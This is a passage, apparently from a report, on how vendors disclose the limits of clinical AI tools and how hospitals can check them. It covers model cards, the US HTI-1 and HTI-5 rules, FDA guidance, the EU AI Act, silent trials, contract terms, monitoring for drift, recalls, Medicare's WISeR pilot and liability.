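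Publishing this card could lose a vendor sales. A hospital comparing it with a rival's brochure may conclude that the rival's product has fewer problems, when the rival has only looked for fewer. The vendor can explain this to the hospital, but it can't make rivals test whether rulers in images affect their models' results. This is one of the better arguments for legally requiring vendors to list known failures, because the list puts a vendor at less of a disadvantage when every competitor has to produce one.

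A smaller problem is that the card is too long to read during a consultation, and doctors should not have to. The vendor can show on the screen the few facts that matter for the patient, and write the card for the people who choose, configure and monitor the product.

### How much vendors disclose

Vendors' documents usually contain much less than this. Lu and colleagues, the Stanford researchers who found basic accuracy figures missing from Epic's model briefs, also checked those briefs against 220 recommendations from 15 published reporting guidelines. The typical brief met about 40% of the recommendations that applied to it.

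No vendor could fit answers to 220 recommendations on a readable card, and the invented card above would also miss many of them, so a score of 40% is less damning than it sounds. The specific omissions are more worrying than the score. A hospital can manage without knowing which software library Epic used, but it needs the positive predictive value to plan its nurses' workload.

Epic's briefs go to customers, and the documents that anyone can read contain even less information. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored the public summaries of 1,012 AI devices the FDA had authorised by the end of 2024. Summaries earned points for reporting details such as the source of the data, the patients' characteristics and the measures of accuracy, and they averaged 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half mentioned no clinical study, and more than half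 gave no measure of performance.

Scores rose by only about 0.9 points after 2021, when the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and Britain published voluntary principles calling for clearer information. The principles seem to have had little effect, though other changes over the same years could have raised or lowered the scores.

These scores measure only what the public can see, so a hospital reading the summary of a low-scoring product cannot tell whether the vendor skipped the tests or ran them without reporting them. A high score does not show that a product is good, because a vendor earns the same point for reporting a sensitivity of 50% as for reporting one of 95%.

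### The US requirement for model cards

The federal health IT office, ONC, tried to close this gap through its certification programme. Its rule known as HTI-1 required vendors of certified record software to supply 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they provided, such as a sepsis alert. The requirement began in January 2025. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains, the attributes covered:

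- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it was meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

Vendors also had to manage the risks of these tools. Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and 96% reported having it in 2021.

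The rule set no minimum accuracy, so a vendor could comply by disclosing a poor result. It did not cover separate products such as the skin-lesion tool, whose vendor does not sell certified record software. It also did not make the cards public. When ONC adopted the rule, Healthcare Dive reported that the information would go to "a limited set of identified users". Outside researchers, who found most of the faults in Epic's first sepsis model, gained no right to read the cards.

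ONC has now abolished the requirement through a second rule, HTI-5, which it finalised on 26 October 2026. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. It removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the tools' risks. Pennic notes that the removal includes the duty to review and update the information regularly.

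#### ONC's reasons

ONC made its case in the proposed rule it published in December 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Vendors had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. ONC added that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened or changed any attribute.

ONC also had no evidence of the benefits it had predicted. When it wrote HTI-1, it estimated that disclosure would lead hospitals to choose better sepsis models and save up to $3 billion over ten years. It now said its assumption about the value of the information had been wrong.

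The third argument was that HTI-1 was unfair because it applied to vendors of certified record software but not to other technology companies selling similar tools. ONC acknowledged that it had no power to bind them all. Finally, ONC said that the requirements were a burden that held back innovation, and cited a January 2025 executive order telling agencies to remove barriers to American leadership in AI.

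Nonalgorithmic reports that the final rule gives much the same reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care.

Some of this evidence is weak. The statement about clinicians' time comes from a letter by the EHR Association, which represents the companies that had to write the cards. ONC published its proposal less than a year after the requirement began, and the lack of public evidence that anyone used the cards may only mean that nobody had studied their use. Record software can log who opens a page, so ONC could have asked the vendors how often the cards were opened.

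The projected savings from HTI-5 don't show what the model cards cost. Pennic reports that the rule as a whole should save $1.55 billion, or about $108 million a year. But the rule also drops 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven others (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

ONC does have a point about results. Many hospitals were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model eight months after the cards became compulsory, so the cards had not persuaded them to switch.

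#### The critics' reply

ONC had planned to remove 34 criteria but removed only 14, keeping those on privacy and security, among others. It still removed model cards, although a large majority of the comments opposed doing so. The EHR Association (2026) said it was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but did not mention the cards.

According to Nonalgorithmic, some commenters argued that ONC had counted the wrong readers, since a nurse on a night shift was never likely to open a model card. They said the people who needed it worked in governance, purchasing and patient safety. These staff needed it before the hospital switched the tool on, and could use it later to compare what the vendor had promised with what the tool did.

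This is the critics' best argument, and it fits how hospitals use other technical documents. A surgeon does not read a scalpel's sterilisation records during an operation, but somebody in the hospital does. Still, ONC's statement covered administrators as well as doctors and nurses, and the critics have given no figures for how many safety or purchasing teams used the cards.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered ONC's reasons one by one in the California Department of Justice's February 2026 letter. In 2022, his office had begun asking hospitals how they checked the decision tools they bought. Many said they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally could not see how the vendor had built the model, because the vendor treated that information as a trade secret.

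Bonta also cited a survey by CHAI, in which about 90% of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. Bonta argued that ONC should improve the cards if some hospitals found them hard to use. He also argued that ONC shouldn't stop regulating the companies it could just because it couldn't regulate them all, especially since nearly all hospitals buy certified software.

The survey is modest support, because organisations that join a coalition for trustworthy AI are likely to favour transparency, and respondents may call something important without using it. The inquiry began before the cards existed, so its early findings show that hospitals needed information but can't show whether the cards supplied it.

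Bonta's point about the hospitals' own legal duties is harder to answer. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health care, and its regulations require a hospital to make reasonable efforts to find out which of its decision tools use race, sex, age or disability as an input. HTI-5 leaves that duty in place but removes the vendor's duty to supply the information. A hospital can still ask for that information in the contract, but a small hospital has little bargaining power with a large vendor.

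The vendor of a certified product has already written its model cards, so keeping them takes much less work than writing them from scratch. The vendor could also publish them, which HTI-1 did not require.

### When advice to clinicians escapes FDA regulation

ONC's argument that the FDA can look after safety works only for software that the FDA regulates. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance issued in January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. To qualify, software has to meet four conditions in the statute:

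- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a sensor, such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

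The skin-lesion tool fails the first condition because it analyses a photograph to look for disease. It would still be a device even if the vendor published every weight in the network. Products that analyse mammograms or retinal photographs fail for the same reason. Software that advises patients instead of professionals cannot qualify either.

For other products, the last condition makes secrecy and complexity a legal risk. Suppose a company sells software that recommends an antibiotic from the patient's test results. A doctor can check each step if the screen shows the eGFR, the allergy and the guideline passage behind the recommendation. If it shows only which drug a neural network selected, the doctor cannot review the basis for the recommendation, and the company may need FDA authorisation.

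#### What counts as the basis

It is hard to say what counts as the basis that a doctor must be able to review. On a strict reading, it is the reason for a particular recommendation for a particular patient. An additive model could meet that test because a doctor can see how much each measurement added, but a large network could not. On a looser reading, the doctor only needs to know what information the model used, what data it learned from and how well it did in tests.

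The previous version of the FDA's guidance, from 2022, emphasized documentation. It recommended a plain-language account of the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, along with the patient information the software had used and any that was missing. A vendor that followed this advice would have written most of a model card. But even a complete card might not let a doctor review a neural network's individual recommendations.

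A post hoc explanation does not solve the problem, because it may not be the real basis for the recommendation. But a doctor can judge the recommendation directly against a cited guideline.

The statute roughly follows the two sides of the debate about black boxes. It leaves clinicians to check advice when they can, and otherwise sends the product to a regulator, as defenders of opaque models say should happen to a drug whose mechanism nobody understands. The 510(k) route is the weak point because it can clear an opaque product without anyone measuring its effect on patients.

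#### What the FDA relaxed

The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a risk score for a particular disease, or one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. It also counted software that supported urgent decisions, because a doctor with minutes to act has no time to review anything.

The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, petitioned the FDA in 2023 to withdraw the guidance, arguing that the agency had added conditions that Congress did not write into the statute. The statute does use the plural "recommendations", but it does not explicitly require more than one for each patient.

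In the January 2026 version, the FDA relaxed its position on single recommendations. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Under the old approach, vendors had an incentive to pad a correct answer with worse ones to produce a list.

The case against the change is that somebody has to decide when only one option is appropriate, and that is often what the doctor is asking. A single confident answer may also discourage the doctor from considering alternatives.

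Experiments give only limited support to this second worry. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often when it listed five diagnoses than when it gave one. But the study covered diagnosis from scans, and doctors choosing a drug may not behave the same way.

In January the FDA reduced how much decision support it intends to oversee. In October, in HTI-5, ONC cited the FDA's responsibility for safety as a reason to stop requiring model cards. With both changes, no federal rule will require transparency about predictive tools outside FDA review after 28 December, except for the information hospitals need to comply with the discrimination rule.

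A vendor that relies on the exclusion should write down how its product meets each condition. It should also test the last condition, that doctors can independently review the advice, by planting errors such as a wrong kidney function value. The FDA does not require this test, but if doctors cannot find the errors from the information on the screen, the vendor's claim to meet that condition is hard to defend.

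### The FDA's sample model card

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices includes a model card template. The template has entries for the version, intended use and users, development and testing data, performance, and known risks and limits. The draft also shows a completed card for a hypothetical device inside a 510(k) summary.

The choice of the 510(k) summary matters because the FDA publishes these summaries, which averaged 3.3 points out of 17. If vendors included the FDA's completed card in them, a hospital could compare two products before speaking to either company's sales staff.

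The FDA has not yet finalised the draft, which would let vendors use a format other than the model card. The final version would not apply to devices already on the FDA's list until their vendors applied to change them.

A vendor preparing an application now should use the template anyway, because the reviewers wrote it and it shows which questions they expect to ask. The skin-lesion card would need few changes to fit the template. The vendor would move the test results and failure modes under the FDA's headings, then add the comparison with the point score and the list of claims it declines to make.

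The template also lets the vendor be vague. "Performance may be reduced in images of poor quality" would fill the entry for limitations as well as the row on blur does. A regulator can require an entry, but a reviewer has to ask how much performance is reduced to get a useful one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union is stricter, at least on paper. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if EU device law requires an independent body to assess the device before sale. The law requires this for most diagnostic software, because it covers software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so the skin-lesion tool would be high-risk in Europe.

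Article 13 of the Act deals with transparency. A vendor has to design a high-risk system so that those who use it professionally can interpret its output and use it appropriately. It also has to supply instructions that include:

- the intended purpose
- the level of accuracy, with the measures used, and anything that could foreseeably change it
- foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could endanger health or safety
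- where appropriate, the performance for the specific groups of people the system is meant for
- where appropriate, information about the input data and the data used for training and testing
- the measures for human oversight
- the maintenance the system needs

This is close to a model card that documents failure modes, and it would be compulsory. A large company that breaks these duties could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

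Under the Act, a hospital must be able to interpret a system's output, but it does not have to understand how the model produced it. The Act therefore does not ban black boxes or require interpretable models. A statement such as "In our test, 22 of 100 lesions with this result were melanomas" would probably help to meet the requirement, even though the network stays opaque. The instructions must describe any technical features the system has that help to explain its output, but Article 13 does not require a vendor to add a heatmap.

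The Act also gives people affected by certain AI decisions a right to an explanation. The right applies to a separate list of high-risk uses, such as deciding who is eligible for public health services. It does not apply to a system that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device, so a patient could not use it to demand the reasons for a melanoma score.

Another article, on human oversight, directly affects the design of the screen. It requires the vendor to make it possible for the people overseeing the system to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override its output. A warning in the manual might satisfy an inspector, but experiments on automation bias suggest it would do little to help patients.

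#### When the duties begin

The rules for AI in medical devices were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The European Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the date to 2 August 2028.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's device laws that would move medical devices to another part of the AI Act. The high-risk duties would then no longer apply to them directly, but the Commission could write similar requirements into the device rules. Device makers have long complained that two overlapping laws mean two sets of paperwork. The move risks losing some of the transparency duties.

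EU device law already requires instructions that state the device's intended purpose, the patients and users it is for, its performance, its remaining risks and when it should not be used, so vendors cannot wait until 2028 to start disclosing. A vendor selling the skin-lesion tool in Europe today would need most of the card's first part and the known risks from the second.

Vendors give the European instructions for use to the hospital, not to the public, and the same was true of the model cards under HTI-1. The FDA's summaries are public but often nearly empty. So for an ordinary diagnostic tool, neither American nor European law makes the vendor publish its full list of failure modes. If a vendor wants researchers, patients and rival companies to be able to check its claims, it has to put the list on its website itself.

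## Checking the product before purchase and after release

From 28 December, no federal rule will require US vendors of health record software to supply model cards. A hospital that wants one should ask before it signs, while it can still decide not to buy. After the sale, the hospital sees how the product behaves on its own patients and the vendor can compare many hospitals, so each has information the other needs.

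### Questions for the vendor

The AMA guide lists vendors' answers that should prompt doctors to ask more. One is that the product was "validated", with no explanation of how. That could mean it was tested on old records from the hospital where it was trained, or on new patients elsewhere, which would be much stronger evidence. Another is that the product has "no notable biases", without separate results for different groups of patients.

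Here are two invented sets of answers about the skin-lesion tool:

| Question | Opaque answer | Documented answer |
|---|---|---|
| How did you test it? | It is clinically validated. | On 10,400 lesions at 12 general practices that supplied no training data |
| How did you decide which lesions were melanomas? | Experts labelled them. | By biopsy or a year of follow-up |
| How much data is behind the results? | Over 60,000 images | 208 melanomas in the test. The 60,000 images were for training. |
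| Where does it do worse? | We found no notable bias. | It flagged 12 of 20 pink melanomas. We have too few cases on dark skin to judge. |
| Who uses it now? | Leading health systems | Three groups of practices with patients like yours, and one that stopped. You may call all four. |
| What happens when you change the model? | You always get the latest version. | You get 60 days' notice and new test results, and you can keep the old version for six months. |
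| Who monitors it? | Our AI monitors itself. | We check four measures every week and phone you if one crosses a set limit. |

A good answer from a vendor often discloses weaknesses in the product. A vendor that cannot name any group of patients for whom its product performs worse has probably not looked for one. The hospital can reasonably sign a confidentiality agreement to see the model's weights or details of the training data, but it should not accept one that covers test results or known failures.

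The people who will work around the product should ask questions too. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) covers a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology. He said a surgeon can explain what a new system makes possible, while the anaesthetist knows whether it leaves enough room to reach the patient. He also advised buyers to check whether a device's existing users work in settings like their own, and to get an independent assessment where they can.

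### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the product runs on a hospital's current patients, but the people treating them cannot see its output. The University of Minnesota's health system tested Epic's Deterioration Index this way. This protects patients from an unproven product and gives cleaner results. If doctors could see a sepsis alert and gave antibiotics early, the patient might stay well and the correct alert could look like a false alarm.

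Before the trial starts, the hospital should write down what results would persuade it to buy. It should then measure:

- the answer rate, with the reason for each refusal
- how often inputs are missing or arrive late
- sensitivity and positive predictive value at the threshold it plans to use, with patients who got no result counted separately
- the number of alarms each clinician would receive per shift
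- how long before the clinicians' own first suspicion each correct alarm came
- calibration, and results for the main groups of patients

Suppose a group of practices sends the skin-lesion tool 500 photographs a week. Because the practices have chosen a strict setting, the tool refuses 20% of the photographs and scores the other 400, of which about 8 show melanomas. One week is enough to estimate the refusal rate to within about 4 percentage points, but 8 melanomas are too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. Three months would provide about 100 melanomas. If the tool flagged 90 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 83% to 94%.

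Missed melanomas are hard to count because doctors biopsy only the lesions that worry them. If both the doctor and the tool miss a melanoma, nobody finds out, and the tool's sensitivity looks higher than it is. Practices can reduce this problem by re-examining a random sample of cleared lesions several months later.

They also need a plan for the opposite case, in which the hidden score is very high but the doctor has sent the patient home. A dermatologist outside the care team could review such cases every few days and call patients back. The doctor's original decision would already be on record, so the review would do little damage to the trial.

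Clinicians don't see the product's advice during a silent trial, so the trial cannot show whether they will follow wrong advice or ignore right advice. If the trial goes well, the hospital should turn the product on for a small group of clinicians and audit their decisions before extending it to everyone.

### Contract terms

HTI-1 required vendors to supply 31 facts about each predictive tool. Nonalgorithmic suggests that hospitals write the same 31 into their purchase agreements and require them again with every model update. This saves a hospital's lawyers from inventing a list, and most record vendors have already prepared the answers. Several other terms are worth adding:

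| Subject | What the hospital should ask for |
|---|---|
| Test data | Results as counts for each group of patients, and a set of test cases that the hospital can run itself |
| Model changes | Written notice, new results on the same tests, and the right to go back to the old version |
| Monitoring | The measures the vendor will track, how often it will report them, and the limits at which it must call |
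| Logs | Every input, output and version number, in a format the hospital can read |
| Publication | The right to publish its own results, including bad ones, and to share them with other hospitals |
| Switching off | The right to stop using the product at any time without a penalty |

Vendors will probably resist the publication term most, since a badly run test could damage a good product's reputation. The hospital can offer the vendor 30 days to comment on a draft, but no veto. Without the publication term, other buyers may never hear of a problem.

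The right to switch a product off is useful only if someone on duty can use it. Schabacker told buyers to decide who has this authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management separates the decisions to override the product for one patient, suspend it across a unit, and restore it. In the skin-lesion example, any doctor could override a score, the practice manager could suspend the tool, and only the clinical safety lead could restore it. A practice should rehearse these steps to find problems, such as a required password that only one person may know.

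### What the vendor should track after release

Changes in the inputs are usually the earliest sign of a problem. The vendor can compare each week's photographs with those in its test by brightness, camera, body site and patients' ages. It can also track the answer rate daily. Neither check requires a diagnosis, so both can reveal a problem before a patient is harmed. However, a product's accuracy can fall even when its inputs are normal and its answer rate is steady.

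Calibration takes longer to check because the vendor has to wait for biopsies and follow-up. A simple check is to add up the scores and compare the total with the number of melanomas found. If the tool gives 5,200 lesions an average score of 2%, it predicts 104 melanomas. Suppose doctors find 130, which is 26 more. Chance alone would typically shift the count by about √104, or 10, so the surplus is about 2.5 times the usual variation. The tool may be underestimating risk, or the practices may be seeing patients who are more likely to have melanoma.

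Clinicians override the product when they go against its output, for example by referring a patient it did not flag. A sudden rise in overrides may mean that doctors have noticed a fault. A very low rate is harder to interpret, because the tool could be excellent or doctors could have stopped thinking about its advice. The vendor should ask for a reason with each override and check a sample of the cases against the final diagnosis.

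### One alarm, step by step

Suppose that the practices' refusal rate, normally 20%, rises to 27% one week. That is 135 refusals instead of about 100. With 500 cases, the standard error of the weekly rate, meaning its typical chance variation, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 500) = 0.0179, or about 1.8 percentage points

The 7-point rise is therefore about 3.9 standard errors. If nothing had changed, a week this bad would occur roughly once in 10,000 weeks.

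The formula assumes that refusals are independent, but one clinic with a broken lamp can produce dozens of bad photographs at once. The vendor should therefore also look at how much the refusal rate varied in past weeks. If it typically moved by 3 points from week to week, a 7-point rise would be only 2.3 times the normal variation.

The vendor also has to decide when to raise an alarm. With a limit of two standard errors in either direction, each measure sets off a false alarm about once in 22 weeks. A vendor that tracks ten independent measures would get a false alarm about every two weeks, and its staff would soon stop investigating them. With a limit of three standard errors, the ten measures together would produce a false alarm about once in 37 weeks.

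When the alarm sounds, the practices should first make sure that doctors are examining the extra patients who got no score. The vendor should then check whether it released an update that week or changed how it counts refusals. If it did neither, it can break the refusals down by reason:

| Reason for refusal | Normal week | This week |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred or dark photograph | 40 | 42 |
| Phone software not on the approved list | 5 | 37 |
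| Unfamiliar image | 15 | 16 |
| Score too uncertain | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 135 |

Nearly all the extra refusals come from phone software. If they also come from a few practices whose phones updated automatically on Monday, the vendor has found the likely cause without examining the network. The vendor should photograph the same lesions with the old and new software, compare the scores, and approve the new software only if they match. In the meantime, the practices can use phones that have not updated.

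Loosening the gate would immediately bring the refusal rate back to 20%, but the tool would then score photographs that nobody had tested it on. A sharp fall in refusals deserves the same attention as a rise, because a week at 12% could mean that the gate has stopped working.

### Incidents and model changes

When a doctor reports that the tool missed a melanoma, the vendor should save the photograph, the score, the version number and the text on the screen, then find out what the doctor did next. It should search its logs from every customer for similar lesions. If it finds a pattern, it should warn all customers and update the model card.

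US law requires vendors of regulated devices to tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have contributed to, usually within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the vendor, and serious injuries to the vendor. These rules do not cover products outside FDA regulation, so a hospital that buys a note-drafting tool should write incident reporting into the contract.

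Fixing a failure often means changing the model, and the FDA normally has to review a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. To avoid a new application each time, a vendor can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The FDA reviews the plan once, and the vendor can then make the changes it describes. The plan has three parts, illustrated here for the skin-lesion tool:

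- A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the network on photographs from new phones.
- A protocol for making and testing them. The new version might have to find at least as many melanomas as the old one, with no more false alarms, at practices that supplied no training data.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks, including the risk that better results on new phones come with worse results on old ones.

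If the new version fails a test in the protocol, the vendor cannot release it under the plan. The vendor also cannot use the plan to start selling the tool for children, because that would change the intended use.

These plans let vendors fix problems faster, but a hospital can also receive a retrained model without new FDA review. The hospital should ask for a copy of the plan before buying. It should also rerun its own test cases after each update, since a version that improves results on average can still do worse in one hospital.

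### What recalls and incident reports reveal

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. A recall can be a software correction and does not always take a product off the market. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, so hospitals should watch a new device most closely at the start.

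Most of the recalled devices had not been through a clinical trial. This is consistent with limited testing leading to recalls, but it isn't proof, because most AI devices reach the market without a trial.

Incident reports are a less useful guide. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) found 943 reports in the FDA's database for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, nearly all of them about a handful of products. The other devices probably had failures that went unreported. A melanoma missed by software looks like any other missed melanoma, and a doctor who does not suspect the software has no reason to file a report.

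Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* notes that until 2019, an FDA programme called Alternative Summary Reporting kept the public from seeing many of the reports that vendors filed.

### What Medicare found when it checked its vendors

Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people, has had to check AI products that it did not build. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there now need advance approval to be sure that Medicare will pay for 13 services, including steroid injections in the spine. Private companies use AI to review the requests, and a clinician must review every denial. The software helps decide about payment, not diagnosis, but a wrong or late answer can still delay treatment.

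The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, found problems within weeks. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March:

- Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some of them for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three.
- Zyter had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.
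- Virtix Health had drawn complaints about blank or incomplete letters, and CMS questioned its pattern of denials.
- Innovaccer had missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal.

Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a compressed start and said its clinical reviews were unaffected.

The letters became public only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for them. Other records EFF obtained show that, about a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that it had not fully tested its software. The company said it would approve every request until the software was ready. Its approval rate in that period would have looked excellent but would not have measured how well the software worked.

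The records also show a weak safeguard in the contracts. CMS pays the companies a share of the money saved when they deny requests, and says it guards against wrong denials by linking their pay to quality scores. But a low score cuts the payment by only 5 to 10%. The companies have a stronger incentive in losing the payment for any denial that a patient overturns on appeal, but this protects only patients who appeal.

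The best-known figures from the pilot concern Texas and come from *Washington Post* reporting, which EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) cites, not from the records EFF obtained. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that about 62% of requests were approved on first submission, and that the share rose to 84% after physicians at Cohere Health, the company that handles Texas, reviewed them. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that were not approved immediately (22 of every 38).

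The software may have handled those 22 correctly by approving only the clear cases and passing the rest to a person, as a cautious product should. Some requests may also have lacked documents, since Cohere's chief medical officer expects approval rates to rise as doctors learn what to submit. Nobody has published how many of the 62 quick approvals or the 16 final refusals were correct. The figures show how much the physicians' review mattered, which CMS would not know if Cohere had recorded only the final decisions.

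Checking was much better at finding late letters and broken portals than at measuring accuracy. After reviewing about 1,000 pages of records, EFF wrote that little was known about the AI systems themselves. A report from Senator Cantwell's office quotes a complaint that doctors in Washington State were having familiar treatments denied "with no explanation". Hanson adds that the letters do not establish whether any patient lost necessary care. Complaints will not show how accurate a product is, so a buyer that wants to know has to require accuracy tests in the contract.

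### The plan to track devices across hospitals

One hospital may see too few cases to notice a fault that would be obvious in data from fifty hospitals. In November 2026, Schabacker announced that ECRI had received an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in everyday clinical use. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build it, and wants to measure how devices perform over time. ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports about AI products, and has begun to receive them.

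Tracking and reporting would each catch problems the other misses. Reports depend on somebody noticing a failure, while routine measurement could detect a slow decline that no single doctor would see. But according to Health Data Management, Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or hospital names, so a hospital buying a product now cannot count on the plan.

The FDA is unlikely to do all the checking itself. It can order a vendor to study a device after release, but the agency has said this power is limited and that it lacks the resources to expand such surveillance much, as Paragon Health Institute explains.

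### Who is responsible for harm

In October 2026 the AMA published a brief on who should answer for harm from clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief gives separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA thinks doctors should not be the last barrier between AI and patients when they have so little say in how others build and deploy the tools. It also wants legal protection for doctors who used a tool as intended, according to *AMA Outlines Shared Liability for AI-Related Patient Harm* (Pierce, 2026).

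The division of responsibility is easier to apply when a product has a detailed model card, because without one the vendor, the hospital and the doctor can all plausibly blame one another. Suppose the skin-lesion tool misses a pink melanoma. If the vendor knew about this weakness and left it off the card, the vendor looks most at fault. If the card listed it but the hospital never passed the warning on, the hospital looks most at fault. If the doctor had read the warning and still sent home a patient with a growing pink lump, much of the responsibility is the doctor's.

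The AMA represents doctors, so it unsurprisingly wants others to share their liability, and the brief is not law. Protecting doctors too broadly from liability could also weaken their reason to check the output. But the AMA's argument about control is reasonable, since a doctor cannot test a neural network or read a contract that the hospital signed.

A contract can undo a fair division of liability. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. Such a clause makes one party cover the other's losses, so a hospital should check whether it is agreeing to pay for the vendor's mistakes. Hospitals also can't wait for new AI laws to settle the matter. In PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can't Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), the health lawyer Alaap Shah points out that existing laws already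 apply to AI products, even if lawmakers wrote them for other purposes.

Opacity may increase the vendor's legal risk. Under the US learned intermediary rule, a device maker can escape some liability if it told the doctor about the risks and the doctor then chose the device for the patient. Paragon Health Institute argues that the rule would not protect makers of complex AI that doctors cannot properly assess. Courts may disagree, but a vendor that has published its product's failure modes can much more easily argue that the doctor knew the risks.

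### Whether small hospitals can do this

A common objection is that only large hospitals have the staff for silent trials and weekly monitoring. If so, rules requiring both would leave small hospitals without useful products, or with products that nobody checks.

The objection is stronger for some of the work, because hiring more staff would not help. A single practice that sends the skin-lesion tool 10 photographs a week would see about 10 melanomas a year, and the tool would score about 8 of them. Collecting 100 scored melanomas would therefore take about 12 years. Even to detect the rise in refusals from 20% to 27% at three standard errors, the practice would need about 300 cases, or 30 weeks.

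The vendor does not have this problem, because it can receive data from every practice, and fifty such practices together send 500 photographs a week. This is a good reason to make the vendor responsible for most of the monitoring and for reporting each site's results alongside the others'. Small hospitals can also negotiate as a group, which gives them more influence over the contract.

Paragon Health Institute proposes two ways to keep the cost down. For products that adapt to new data, the vendor's original test cases could be rerun at increasingly long intervals, so hospitals would not have to assemble and label their own. For products whose design makes their outputs vary, hospitals using the same device would pool summary figures in a registry, without exchanging patient records.

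The registry would help small hospitals most. Repeating the original test is a cheap way to detect changes in the software, but it misses changes in the patients. Paragon's plan also concentrates on products that can give different answers to the same input. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model was a fixed formula that always gave the same answer to the same input, so the plan could have missed one of the best-documented failures in the field.

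A small hospital can do some checks with almost no staff. It can ask for the model card, call a similar hospital that uses the product, and name the person who can switch it off. It can also keep 50 old cases with known diagnoses and rerun them after every update, which might take an afternoon. Fifty cases are too few to measure accuracy, but they can reveal that a new version has started rejecting the hospital's photographs or mixing up units.

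A hospital should not buy a product that the vendor will not monitor and the hospital cannot monitor itself. For ward patients, the hospital can still use the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), whose formula does not change without notice.
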